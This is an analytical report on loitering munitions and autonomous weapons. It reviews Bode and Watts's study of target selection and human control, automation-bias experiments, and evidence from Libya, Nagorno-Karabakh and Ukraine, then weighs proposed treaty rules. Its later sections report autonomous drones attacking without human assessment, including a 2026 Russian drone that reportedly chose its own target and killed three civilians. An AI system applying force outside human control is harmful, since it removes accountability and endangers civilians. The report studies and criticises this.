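# AutoNorms research on loitering munitions: autonomy, unpredictability and human control

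## How do these weapons select targets, and why might that weaken human control?

A loitering munition is an expendable aircraft that can wait over an area and then crash its warhead into a target. It may automate both movement (following a route, circling, keeping a camera on an object) and targeting (searching for a type of object, identifying it and striking it). In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that automating parts of target selection has already weakened human control over the use of force, even though makers say that a person approves each strike. They published a catalogue of 24 loitering munitions alongside the study. Part of the funding for both came from AutoNorms, a European Research Council project on autonomous weapons and international norms. Bode and Watts track the automation of both movement and targeting, but base their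 argument about human control mainly on targeting. Makers who advertise "autonomous operation" often don't specify which of the two they mean.

The Polish Warmate can automate much of its movement without automating the choice of target. Its operator can enter a route, tell it to circle an area, or have it fly straight in the direction the camera points. In 2020, Steve Gitlin, marketing chief of the American maker AeroVironment, described his company's aircraft similarly, saying that the operator indicates what the camera should look at and the onboard computer flies the aircraft. Functions like these save the operator work, but they also carry the weapon a long way from the person who launched it.

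In automatic target recognition, software compares sensor data, such as a camera image, a heat pattern or a radio emission, with a target profile, the pattern used to represent a target. The profile only approximates what the user wants to hit. Bode and Watts, drawing on earlier surveys, report that most such software was still rudimentary, and reliable mainly for large, distinct objects such as tanks, missiles and radar installations. Background clutter, bad weather and decoys make it less reliable. People are much harder to identify as targets because whether a soldier may lawfully attack someone depends on context. For example, a heat sensor would record much the same pattern from a fighter just before and just after he surrendered.

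### The Harpy and the Harop

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed the Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air defence radars. Radars suit automated targeting because they emit signals that a seeker can recognise. Before launch, a person sets a loitering area. The Harpy flies there along a stored route or by GPS and circles for up to nine hours, according to IAI, while its seeker searches for emissions in preset frequency bands. When a signal matches, the Harpy homes in on the source and destroys it. No one needs to look at the target first. If the radar shuts down before impact, the Harpy can break off and return to loitering. The person who launches it therefore decides to destroy any enemy radar in a given area and period, and the signal matching determines which one.

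This makes the Harpy the standard example of an autonomous weapon system (AWS). Once activated, it applies force when sensor data match a stored profile, without a person assessing those data. IAI itself describes it as "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system" in its *MSL HARPY NG Brochure* (2025). Bode and Watts could not verify whether any military has used it autonomously, and they note that IAI developed a datalink in the early 2000s through which a person could designate targets remotely.

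With the Harop, which IAI unveiled in 2009, the company added a daytime and infrared camera and a two-way link to a ground station. The operator can now step in at four points:

1. Before or at launch, by setting the area in which the Harop will wait.
2. During the flight, by changing its path or moving it to another area.
3. Before the attack, by inspecting the target on video and judging whether to strike.
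4. During the attack, by waving it off, after which the same munition can attack again.

IAI markets this as operation with a "man in the loop", but the phrase covers more than one role. On Bode and Watts's scale, a person is *in* the loop when they deliberate about each target or pick from a list, *on* the loop when they approve or veto a target that the system has identified, and *out* of the loop when the system attacks without them. A Harop operator who finds a target on the video feed is in the loop. But Bode and Watts also describe makers advertising munitions as human-in-the-loop when operators authorise strikes on targets that the system has designated, which their scale classes as on the loop. The difference matters because an operator who only approves strikes starts from a target the system has already chosen.

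A camera does not determine how a weapon works, either. The smaller Mini Harpy has both a camera and a radar seeker, and IAI advertises it as "Fully Autonomous & MITL" (man in the loop). IAI's brochure *MINI HARPY* (2025) lists automatic search and engagement of stationary and moving targets "of all types", not just radars. Bode and Watts call such a technical ability latent when a weapon has it but its users keep a person in charge of the strike. They suspect that a military under pressure would eventually switch it on.

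### Three places to look for control

Bode and Watts assess how automation affects human control using a three-part scheme that two groups published in 2020: the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute with the International Committee of the Red Cross, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Technological control comes from a weapon's design, such as which types of target it can recognise. Situational control comes from limits on where, when and for how long the weapon operates. Decision-making control comes from a person understanding and supervising a specific targeting decision, including what might match the target profile by mistake. Both groups argued that adequate control needs elements of all three.

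Bode and Watts study only situational and decision-making control because, they say, public sources reveal too little about the weapons' technical capabilities and the rules of engagement under which militaries operate them. That is a fair reason, but it leaves them unable to assess design limits such as the Harpy's list of radar frequencies, which may restrain the weapon more than any supervisor could. The secrecy of the rules of engagement also hampers their study of the two kinds of control they do cover, since those rules would state how large a search area a commander may allow and what an operator must check.

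### Why outcomes become harder to foresee

A mortar crew fires at a chosen location, whereas someone who launches a loitering munition may know only what kind of object it will hit and roughly where it will search. A larger search area contains more objects that this person has not assessed, and a longer search allows more time for the situation to change, for example if a convoy leaves or a bus arrives. Both problems are worse in cities, where sensors capture only part of the scene and designers cannot test for everything the weapon will encounter. Bode and Watts quote Article 36, a British organisation that collaborated on their report, for the general rule that operating independently over a larger area or for longer makes a weapon less predictable and so weakens human control.

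Under the law of armed conflict, distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and necessity requires that the attack serve a legitimate military purpose. A commander has to make these judgements about a particular attack, in its own time and setting. If the setting is unknown at launch, the commander either judges with less knowledge or leaves the judgement to whoever watches the video later, which is not possible with an autonomous weapon system.

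Kayser and Pletsch (2023), in *Increasing complexity*, a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explain why older automated weapons raised less alarm. A naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles stays with its crew, who can watch the surroundings and switch it off, and its target profile, projectiles in the sky, is simple. Mobile weapons lose most of these advantages. Kayser and Pletsch ask that users know what will trigger an attack, know the place where the weapon will operate, and be able to limit its area, duration and targets. They do not ask users to master the software, just as drivers do not have to master the combustion engine.

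Unpredictability in this argument has two parts. Technical unpredictability concerns whether a system performs its task as accurately and reliably as it did in testing. Operational unpredictability concerns whether people can anticipate its individual actions in the field. Better engineering therefore addresses only part of the problem. Even if a Harpy hit an enemy radar on every flight, it would still be operationally unpredictable, because nobody would know at launch which radar it would hit or when.

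Machine learning would add to both parts. A learning system extracts patterns from training data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and it may fail where the battlefield differs from those data. An operator may see what it does without being able to tell why. A system that kept learning during a mission might also acquire untested behaviour. In 2023 this was mostly a concern about future weapons, because Bode and Watts found references to AI in the material on only two of the munitions they catalogued, the Turkish Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3.

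The anti-personnel and anti-armour munitions in the catalogue have ranges of 5 to 50 km and can stay in the air for between 15 minutes and six hours. A range of 10 km covers a circle of about 314 square km, and a range of 50 km covers about 7,850 square km. These areas are this report's calculations, not findings of the study.

Those figures are upper bounds. Operators normally set a search area much smaller than the weapon's full reach, and endurance limits how much of it the weapon can search. Suppose, for illustration, that a munition flies at 100 km/h and its camera covers a strip 500 metres wide. With 15 minutes of endurance, it can fly 25 km. If it uses 10 km to reach its search area, it can scan 7.5 square km over the remaining 15 km, or just over 2 per cent of the smaller circle. With six hours, it could scan about 295 square km, nearly the whole circle. On these assumptions, how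 much a weapon can search depends more on flight time than on range.

Area is only a rough measure, and a tight limit on it does little good in a town, where there are more vehicles per square km. These densities are also invented, but if a city has 200 civilian vehicles per square km, there would be 1,000 vehicles in front of the sensor in 5 square km. In those 295 square km of open country, at one vehicle per square km, there would be about 300.

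### When approval is nominal

Most makers respond to these concerns by pointing to the operator who approves each strike. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, argues that we can infer little about the quality of human control from a person's presence. She compares loitering munitions with air defence, where automation turned operators into supervisors who have little to do for long stretches and then only seconds to decide. With loitering munitions, the scene may also change between launch and the request for approval, and the operator may lack the information needed to question what the system proposes. Soldiers who launch small munitions from a backpack make these decisions close to the front, frightened and in a hurry.

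One operator may also have to watch several weapons. WB Group, the Warmate's maker, claims that a single person can effectively control up to ten at once. If all ten identified a target within the same minute, that person would have six seconds for each. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes how a fighter pilot supervising drones may similarly be rushed and miss the one civilian aircraft on a list of proposed targets.

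The best-known part of the argument is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. In 2023 Bode and Watts relied on general human factors research for this point, not on studies of people who operate loitering munitions. Researchers have since run several experiments closer to the subject, with mixed results.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found the strongest effect. In their first experiment, 135 participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall which it had been before deciding whether to fire a missile. A robot gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications, and their accuracy fell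 from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, close to chance. Those who changed their answers had been less confident in them initially. But participants could check the robot's opinion only against their memory, whereas a Harop operator has live video. Holbrook and colleagues also say that they did not set out to model real military procedure.

Studies of military samples look more reassuring. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 West Point cadets 7 or 10 seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. They compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries. According to the rates in their text, cadets changed their answer 6.5 per cent of the time and the public 11.6 per cent. Cadets switched more often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively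 tested (8.5 per cent) than when they heard that testing was still going on (4.6 per cent), as sensible users should. Defense One (2026) reported that cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow mistaken advice. Skill may explain some of this difference, since the cadets scored 77 per cent in the practice rounds and the public 52 per cent, and people who are good at a task have less reason to change their answers.

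The largest test goes further against automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) rebuilt a real targeting support system and tried it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, meaning undue distrust of the machine, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky describes what appears to be the same study, done with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, and more detailed information closed the gap. He complains that scholars repeat the automation-bias claim so often that it may pass for established fact, but warns that his own work is a single study with clear limits.

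The premise that trained soldiers over-trust these systems is now weaker than it looked in 2023. The rest of the argument about approval still holds, because even a sceptical operator with six seconds and a narrow camera view cannot find out who is standing behind the wall. None of these experiments put anyone under fire or in charge of several munitions at once, the conditions that worry Bode and Watts most.

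Distrusting a system's output can also lead to deaths. Kahn and colleagues write that when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output. Bode counts the same disaster among failures caused partly by complex interaction between people and machines. The two readings are compatible, and control failed even though a person was in charge.

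### Do these weapons have wide area effects?

Bode and Watts compare loitering munitions with explosive weapons that humanitarian groups criticise for their wide area effects. They mean that the impact may come anywhere within a large area and that the blast itself may be large.

The argument about blast damage is narrow. The Kargu-2 and the Lancet-3 can reportedly carry thermobaric warheads, which ignite a cloud of fuel and do far more damage to large surfaces than ordinary explosives of the same weight. But the warheads weigh at most 1.3 kg and 3 kg respectively, and the authors accept that the scale of the blast depends on that weight. The damage also doesn't depend on autonomy, since the same charge on a hand-flown drone would do the same harm.

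Location is the more interesting claim, and here the comparison with inaccurate artillery seems to me-too-quickly equate two kinds of uncertainty.

[Correction: the sentence above is garbled and should read: "Location is the more interesting claim, and here the comparison with inaccurate artillery equates two kinds of uncertainty too quickly."]

Unguided shells land scattered around the point their crew aimed at, and they explode whether or not anything military is there. A loitering munition that works properly explodes only at something that matches its target profile. The danger is that it may match the wrong object to that profile, or harm bystanders near a correctly matched target.

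Defenders of the technology draw the opposite conclusion from the same features. Dan Gettinger and Arthur Holland Michel, whose survey Bode and Watts cite, suggested that loitering could help users tell combatants from civilians better than they could with mortars, rockets or small missiles. Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues more broadly in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that long loiter times give more opportunity to observe and evaluate before using force. He contrasts precise weapons with "old-fashioned unguided artillery barrages". Bode and Watts answer that targeting decisions still become more general and the location of the strike less certain.

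Defenders of these weapons have the stronger argument when an operator confirms each target. The target's location is uncertain at launch, but the operator learns it before any force is used and can call off the strike if a civilian walks into view. Observation during a long flight can also add to what the operator knows. A wide search area then weakens human control only to the extent that confirmation is not meaningful, which depends on the operator's time, view and workload. Bode and Watts describe a munition that may strike whatever matches its target profile within a radius of up to 50 km, which would make it an autonomous weapon system (AWS). Yet in their summary for the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, they concluded that loitering munitions appeared not to be in use as AWS at the time.

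The claim is much stronger for a munition that does attack without confirmation, since nobody learns the location until the warhead explodes. Deptula replies that autonomous weapons are not indiscriminate because they "can select targets". That does not follow, because selecting by profile protects civilians only if the profile separates them from lawful targets in the place where the weapon is searching. A profile for human beings may fail to do so within a single street, although a list of military radar frequencies may work tolerably well across a very large area.

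## What do the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine show?

Bode and Watts examined three wars for evidence of whether any military has let a weapon attack by profile alone. They chose Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine because scholars and journalists had already paid so much attention to loitering munitions there. They worked from brochures, news reports, official statements and social media footage. These sources often show that a munition was present, and sometimes what it hit, but hardly ever what an operator saw before the strike, which is what the argument about control depends on.

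### Libya: one paragraph in a UN report

In Libya's civil war, Turkey backed the Government of National Accord and Russia backed the forces of General Khalifa Haftar. *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) is a report of more than 500 pages to the UN Security Council. The Kargu-2, a 7 kg quadcopter from the Turkish company STM, became famous because of paragraph 63. It can fly for 30 minutes and has a range of 10 km.

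The paragraph, which Bode and Watts reproduce, describes an offensive near Tripoli in March 2020. The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

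The panel's wording is ambiguous. The "or" means that ordinary armed drones may have hunted Haftar's forces. A munition that doesn't require a data link may still have had one at the time, and the panel did not state which mode the Kargu-2 was in. The panel mentioned "significant casualties" among Haftar's forces. Both a news article reprinted in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) point out that it did not attribute any death to the Kargu-2.

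Much of the press went further. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by saying that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers in Libya. That claim would be true even if an operator had steered the drone all the way. Axios then added "if confirmed" and noted that nobody knew whether any soldiers had died.

Before the UN report, STM used autonomy as a selling point. In a promotional video from April 2018, it called the Kargu-2 an "autonomous rotary wing attack drone" with "both autonomous and manual modes". In the video, the drone appears to recognise a parked pick-up truck, then strikes it. But STM also promised that the drone could "fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates", which means that a person chooses the location of the strike in advance.

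After the report, STM dropped "autonomous" from the drone's description and wrote that the operator performs the whole strike. In a July 2021 press release, it said the drone used autonomy only for navigation. The company still advertised an automatic target recognition system, though Bode and Watts could find no technical description of it.

STM also denied the story. Hakan Güleryüz, its chief executive at the time, said that the drone could not select a target and attack "unless an operator pushes the button", and a spokesperson called the panel's information "speculative, unverified". Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* covered a fuller statement that Güleryüz gave to the trade press, in which he said that the company's AI served mostly for navigation, but also for "designating and differentiating humans, animals, vehicles". A drone that can tell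 humans from animals and vehicles already has part of what it would need to attack people by profile.

Because STM's new wording followed so soon after the bad publicity, Bode and Watts infer that the company changed its language and not its technology. They are probably right, but this doesn't establish what the drone could do. Even if the drone stayed the same, STM may have exaggerated its autonomy in 2018, when autonomy helped sales, or played it down in 2021, when it had become an embarrassment. Finding out how anyone used the drone in March 2020 would require its logs or its operators' testimony, and Bode and Watts had neither.

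There is even less evidence on the Polish Warmate in Libya. A photograph from April 2020 shows a fuselage that the maker, WB Group, confirmed came from a Warmate. Nobody has established who brought it to Libya, and a Polish defence magazine guessed that it had broken before anyone could use it.

### Nagorno-Karabakh: a bus, and a trap for radars

In April 2016, fighting broke out between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. A spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry said an Azerbaijani Harop had struck a bus carrying Armenian volunteers, killing seven. Footage from the time appears to show a Harop over the territory.

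Bode and Watts present the Harop strike on the bus as the suspected first use of a loitering munition in combat. Their chapter on Ukraine casts doubt on this by citing reports that American special forces had used Switchblades, AeroVironment's loitering munitions, in Afghanistan, and a 2015 US Army award for delivering more than 4,000 of them. They also conclude that too little is known about the strike to say whether the seven volunteers were the first people killed by a "killer robot". If the Harop worked as its maker describes, an operator picked out the bus on video, so we can't learn anything about autonomy from the deaths.

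The Nagorno-Karabakh war of September to November 2020 involved far more of these weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that Azerbaijan had about 50 Harops, 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers, all of Israeli design. Azerbaijan seems to have used loitering munitions first against radars and missile launchers, and later against artillery, armour, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas. Oryx, a group that counts military losses from photographs and video, recorded many destroyed Armenian vehicles and air defence systems. But its records don't identify which munition hit which target, and nobody knows how many of the roughly 4,000 Armenian soldiers who died were killed by loitering munitions.

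In the best-known operation, Azerbaijan reportedly converted old Antonov An-2 biplanes to fly by remote control and sent them towards Armenian air defences as decoys. When the Armenian radars tracked the biplanes, the Harops picked up the signals and dived on their sources. Joël Postma, the analyst whose account Bode and Watts quote, describes the Harop as homing in on radars autonomously, but IAI says that an operator selects the target.

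Both descriptions could be accurate, since an operator may have looked at each radar before the Harop attacked it. If any attack in this war took place without human approval, it was most likely a Harop attack on a radar. Critics would also worry least about this kind of attack, because an air defence radar that is tracking aircraft is very unlikely to be a civilian object.

The makers of the other two munitions also describe an operator in the loop, though not consistently. Elbit calls the SkyStriker "fully autonomous" but says in the same sentence that operators designate the targets. One Elbit official described the operator's part as "really just dragging an icon on the screen", although the operator can abort until two seconds before impact. Reports of the SkyStriker's use remain unconfirmed, but Oryx lists three that crashed and were captured, which suggests Azerbaijan at least flew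 them.

The Orbiter 1K is more relevant to the argument about people as targets, because its maker, Aeronautics, sells it for "missions against soft-shell and human targets". Bode and Watts give its range as 100 km, twice the maximum they give elsewhere for anti-personnel and anti-armour munitions. A 2015 trade report described it as scanning an area, detecting a target and destroying it independently, but a later report described an operator flying it or watching its video throughout. Analysts used footage from 2020 to link an Orbiter to a strike on an Armenian artillery position. Fighting in this war reached towns, but Bode and Watts could not confirm that anyone used loitering munitions there.

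### Ukraine up to January 2023

Both sides in Ukraine used loitering munitions far more often than anyone had in the earlier wars. Bode and Watts count at least six types, and public information about who or what chooses the target varies a great deal from type to type.

| Munition | User | Range and endurance | What is public about the choice of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUB-BLA | Russia | 40 km, 30 minutes | The operator enters coordinates, or the munition works from an image |
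| Lancet-3 | Russia | 40 km, 40 minutes | The operator can inspect the target on video, but the maker also advertises that the munition locates targets autonomously |
| Switchblade 300 | Ukraine | 10 km, 15 minutes | The maker says that the operator must positively confirm the target |
| Phoenix Ghost | Ukraine | Up to 6 hours | Very little |
| Warmate | Ukraine | 30 km, 60 minutes | The operator assesses the target by camera before the strike |
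| Drone40 | Ukraine | 20 km, 60 minutes | The maker's chief executive has promised that it will never attack without human authorisation |

The KUB-BLA provides the clearest evidence of use in a city. In March 2022, photographs began to circulate of unexploded KUBs in Kyiv, their warheads packed with metal balls that scatter on detonation to kill and maim people. Ukrainian officials reported that one hit a tall building in Podil, a historic central district full of flats, churches and museums, and set the roof on fire. But nobody has established what the Russians were aiming at. Bode and Watts think that the intact KUBs either malfunctioned or were brought down by Ukrainian jamming, so where they landed is weak evidence of their intended targets.

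The KUB's targeting is also unclear. Its manufacturer writes that the munition strikes coordinates that an operator sets manually or that come from "an image from a target guidance payload". Bode and Watts take the second mode to mean that operators load a picture of a type of target, which the KUB then searches for. The phrase could equally mean that an operator reads the coordinates off a camera image, in which case a person would choose the target.

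English-language reports often credit the KUB with AI that recognises targets. Bode and Watts traced this claim to a fact sheet that doesn't mention the KUB and describes software the maker was still developing. They cite Gregory Allen, who judged in a May 2022 analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that Russia had probably not used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine, but that this could change.

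Russia used the Lancet-3 in large numbers only from October 2022, mostly against valuable equipment such as howitzers, radars and air defence systems. The evidence that Russia also used it against people comes largely from the Russian side. The state news agency RIA Novosti reported that Lancets with high-explosive or thermobaric warheads hit troops in field fortifications, woods and houses. In several videos, soldiers run away seconds before the impact.

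The United States announced that it would send Ukraine 700 anti-personnel Switchblade 300s, and Australia sent 300 Drone40s. Bode and Watts worry about hurried operators using these weapons near the front, but they did not interview Ukrainian operators, and they acknowledge that the same problem affects other weapons.

Yaroslav Honchar, a Ukrainian lieutenant colonel, said in October 2022 that Ukraine "already conducts fully robotic operations, without human intervention". Bode and Watts quote this early in their study as a sign that operators may not always check targets. Much later, they quote him telling the Associated Press in January 2023 that "We have not crossed this line yet", referring to loitering munitions attacking without human assessment. They don't reconcile the two statements. An "operation" need not be an attack, so he may have meant reconnaissance flights the first time,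 but either way the earlier quotation is weak evidence that operators don't always check targets. It also doesn't contradict Allen, who was writing about Russia.

In the same month, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, called loitering munitions without a human in the loop "a logical and inevitable next step".

### Ukraine since 2023

The Russian and Ukrainian armies first took a smaller step, in which a pilot chooses a target on the video feed and software keeps the drone locked on it for the final approach. Kramer (2026), in the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, calls this "last mile" AI and writes that both countries have built it into several drone models.

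One motive for autonomy is jamming, which cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, often close to the target. A drone that can finish the attack alone no longer needs the link. УНН's *Без GPS и постоянной связи* (2026), from a Ukrainian news agency, describes AI helping drones to navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) discusses how jamming may be losing its effect as a result. Militaries also want to protect their pilots, who, according to Kramer, have become prime targets.

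A drone of this kind is not an autonomous weapon system, because a person has picked the target. But once the link has gone, nobody can call off the strike if a civilian walks up to the target, an ability that makers of loitering munitions advertise. This loss of control is avoidable even under jamming, since pilots in Ukraine also steer drones through fibre-optic cables, which a radio jammer can't block. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, nonetheless fears that battlefield incentives will end human targeting completely.

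Two reports from 2026 describe attacks in which this had already happened. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a drone company, told New Scientist about the earlier one. He said that in 2024 Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front in a "Terminator Mode", in which they would attack whatever they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." According to AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, the drones sent back no video and had no other link to their users, and his company has not repeated the trial.

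The test seems credible, but the claim that the drones killed anyone is a guess, because there was no video and nobody saw it happen. AI Directory, summarising the New Scientist article, reports that piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers in the area and that the team concluded the autonomous drones had killed them. Soldiers at the front may die of many other causes. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones, and a Ukrainian commander told the same magazine that his unit uses only semi-autonomous tools.

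The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is stronger. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small winged Russian drone, exploded near a petrol station in the city and killed three civilians: a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48 (Meduza, *NYT*, 2026). Ukrainian officials and drone experts told Kramer that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where it chose its exact target itself, most likely the propane tanks. The drone never reached the tanks; The Insider writes that it failed to get round a nearby building.

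Investigators had wreckage to examine, which nobody had for the Kargu-2 in Libya. They found no antennas on the drones, so no pilot could have been steering at the end. They also found a small Nvidia computer that can run image recognition, and Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. Neither finding proves that the drone selected its own target, because a drone that follows stored pictures of the terrain to a fixed point might have the same hardware. The claim that it did depends on the unencrypted code, in which Ukrainian officials say they found the types of object the drone was trained to attack.

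Those officials belong to one side in the war, and it is not certain which drone the code came from. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Ukraine analysed chips from drones that had failed to explode. If so, the link to the fatal drone is partly inferred from similar aircraft. Even so, Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

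It is uncertain how often Russia does this. Kramer describes an experimental system under test, but *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) had reported widespread use three days before the strike. Many of the drones may have used AI only to navigate. Ukraine has also tested self-targeting systems, for which Kramer cites Fedorov, by then a former defence minister.

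The Molniya may not count as a loitering munition, since none of these accounts describes it waiting over an area. But if the Ukrainian findings are right, it was an autonomous weapon system whose operators kept tight situational control by sending it to a single petrol station. That control did not protect the people who died, because the operators had chosen a civilian site. Air defence officials in the city say that Russia has aimed these drones at fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centres.

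### Which concerns each war supports

Bode and Watts take from these wars three concerns: uncertain human control, use against people and in populated areas, and wide area effects.

The war in Libya supports the claim about uncertain human control only in the sense that outsiders can't establish how anyone controlled the Kargu-2. It partly supports the claim about attacks on people and in populated areas, since a UN panel described retreating troops as targets, but Bode and Watts found no sign of use in towns. As evidence of wide area effects, they cite the range of the Kargu-2 and the Warmate, and thermobaric warheads that nobody appears to have fitted there.

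In Nagorno-Karabakh, the best-supported concern is use against people, given the strikes on a bus in 2016 and on soldiers in assembly areas in 2020. Apart from the attacks on radars, there is little evidence of weakened human control. The munitions had ranges of 100 to 200 km, but Bode and Watts cite no strike in which one hit the wrong object.

The strongest evidence for the second concern comes from Ukraine, specifically the fragmentation warheads in Kyiv. But the worst civilian harm that Bode and Watts describe there came from Shahed drones, which they don't class as loitering munitions because the drones fly to preset coordinates. The first concern was largely an inference in January 2023, but the Zaporizhzhia strike has since provided much more concrete evidence for it.

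Wide area effects still have the least evidence of the three, even in Ukraine. The Molniya exploded close to where its operators had chosen, and a malfunction or jamming would explain the KUBs in Kyiv better than a search over a wide area. Kokhanovskyy's test comes closest to showing such effects, because the people who launched those quadcopters accepted the death of anyone in the area without knowing who would be there.

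## Which rules do the authors recommend, and what has become of them?

Bode and Watts want a binding treaty on autonomy in weapons, with loitering munitions as one category in it. They recommend that states:

1. Keep a person assessing each specific target in real time. Most makers say that their weapons already work this way, and Bode and Watts want to make it a legal minimum before it erodes. Operators would have to understand how the system finds targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation on the ground, and be able to question what the system proposes.
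2. Limit how long and over what area a weapon may operate, because longer and wider searches make its strikes harder to foresee. A munition that loses contact with its operator should deactivate or destroy itself, or at least be unable to attack people without authorisation.
3. Prohibit machine learning and other unpredictable algorithms in targeting, because people may be unable to predict or explain the resulting decisions, or to hold anyone accountable for them.
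4. Control the environments in which these weapons operate, and keep autonomous weapon systems (AWS) out of populated areas. Makers advertise 18 of the 24 munitions in the catalogue for use in such areas.
5. Prohibit target profiles of people, which 14 of the 24 munitions have, and allow AWS to attack only objects that are military by nature.
6. Publish more about how people control these weapons in specific attacks and how militaries train the operators. Outsiders now depend largely on what makers choose to advertise.

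The phrase "military by nature" comes from the law of armed conflict, under which an object may become a lawful target because of its nature, location, purpose or use. An armoured vehicle is military by nature because it is built for fighting. A bridge is normally civilian, but it can become a lawful target while an army needs it to move troops, and may stop being one once the army has crossed. A camera can recognise both, but its images don't show whether an army needs the bridge that day. The rule therefore excludes targets whose status depends on facts that sensors don't record. People still need to use judgement, because an armoured vehicle may be next to a school or its crew may be trying to surrender.

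### What the authors borrowed

Much of this comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. In 2021 it called for bans on AWS whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on AWS that target people. It wanted states to regulate the rest by limiting their targets, duration, area and situations of use. Bode and Watts quote from that position when they recommend banning AWS that target people and limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

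The authors adopted Article 36's idea of regulating sensor-based targeting as a whole. This lets them discuss automated, autonomous and AI-based weapons together without first deciding which label fits.

The agreement between the three is not independent confirmation, because Richard Moyes of Article 36 and Neil Davison and Georgia Hinds of the ICRC commented on drafts of the study. Bode and Watts also go further than the ICRC in one respect. The ICRC's 2021 position concerns weapons that attack without a person assessing the target, whereas Bode and Watts's proposed ban on machine learning would apply to the targeting functions of any loitering munition, even one whose operator approves every strike.

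### Why a treaty?

Bode and Watts fear that if militaries keep buying weapons with uncertain human control and nobody objects, that level of control will become accepted. In their article for the ICRC's blog, they complain that diplomats who discuss existing weapons at all tend to treat them as examples of "best practices". They think loitering munitions show the opposite. They also consider the matter urgent because nearly 24 states were producing the weapons by mid-2022, up from fewer than ten in 2017.

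Bode and Watts consider voluntary commitments insufficient and favour negotiating a binding instrument. In 2023, 57 states endorsed a call for responsible military AI at the REAIM summit, but the text was not binding and contained few concrete measures. In the same month, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states called for negotiations on a binding instrument.

### Would the rules work?

The recommendations do not fit together perfectly. Requiring a person to assess every specific target in real time would rule out using AWS anywhere, which makes a separate rule against using them in populated areas redundant. Bode and Watts may intend the later rules as a fallback in case states reject the strict one. They also describe with approval a "two-tiered approach", under which states would ban weapons that operate without human control and regulate the others. But this approach leaves unclear whether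 a Harpy that hunts radars over open sea, with nobody checking its targets, would be legal.

The ban on machine learning would be the hardest to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may run different software, and their owner can change it after the inspection. Investigators can sometimes check the software after an attack, as Ukrainians did when they recovered code from Russian drones, but only if they find a readable chip.

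The ban is also very broad. It covers systems that keep learning during a mission, but also recognisers that engineers train in advance and then freeze, which don't change in flight. It would rule out much ordinary image recognition, and might leave militaries with older software that is easier to explain but makes more mistakes. A limit on what a weapon may attack, where and for how long would be easier to check, because investigators can compare it with what the weapon did.

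Jamming creates a different problem. If a munition must destroy itself when it loses contact, an enemy can trigger that by jamming its signal. No army under fire will readily accept this, and both Russia and Ukraine have instead built drones that can finish an attack on their own. Bode and Watts had expected this. They quote Wahid Nawabi, head of AeroVironment, as saying that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today".

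Their alternative safeguard, which prevents unauthorised attacks on people, would work better under jamming. A drone that lost its link could still complete a strike on a tank its pilot had chosen, but it couldn't look for soldiers. The pilot would lose the chance to call off the strike in its last seconds, but a person would still choose the target, which is the more important decision.

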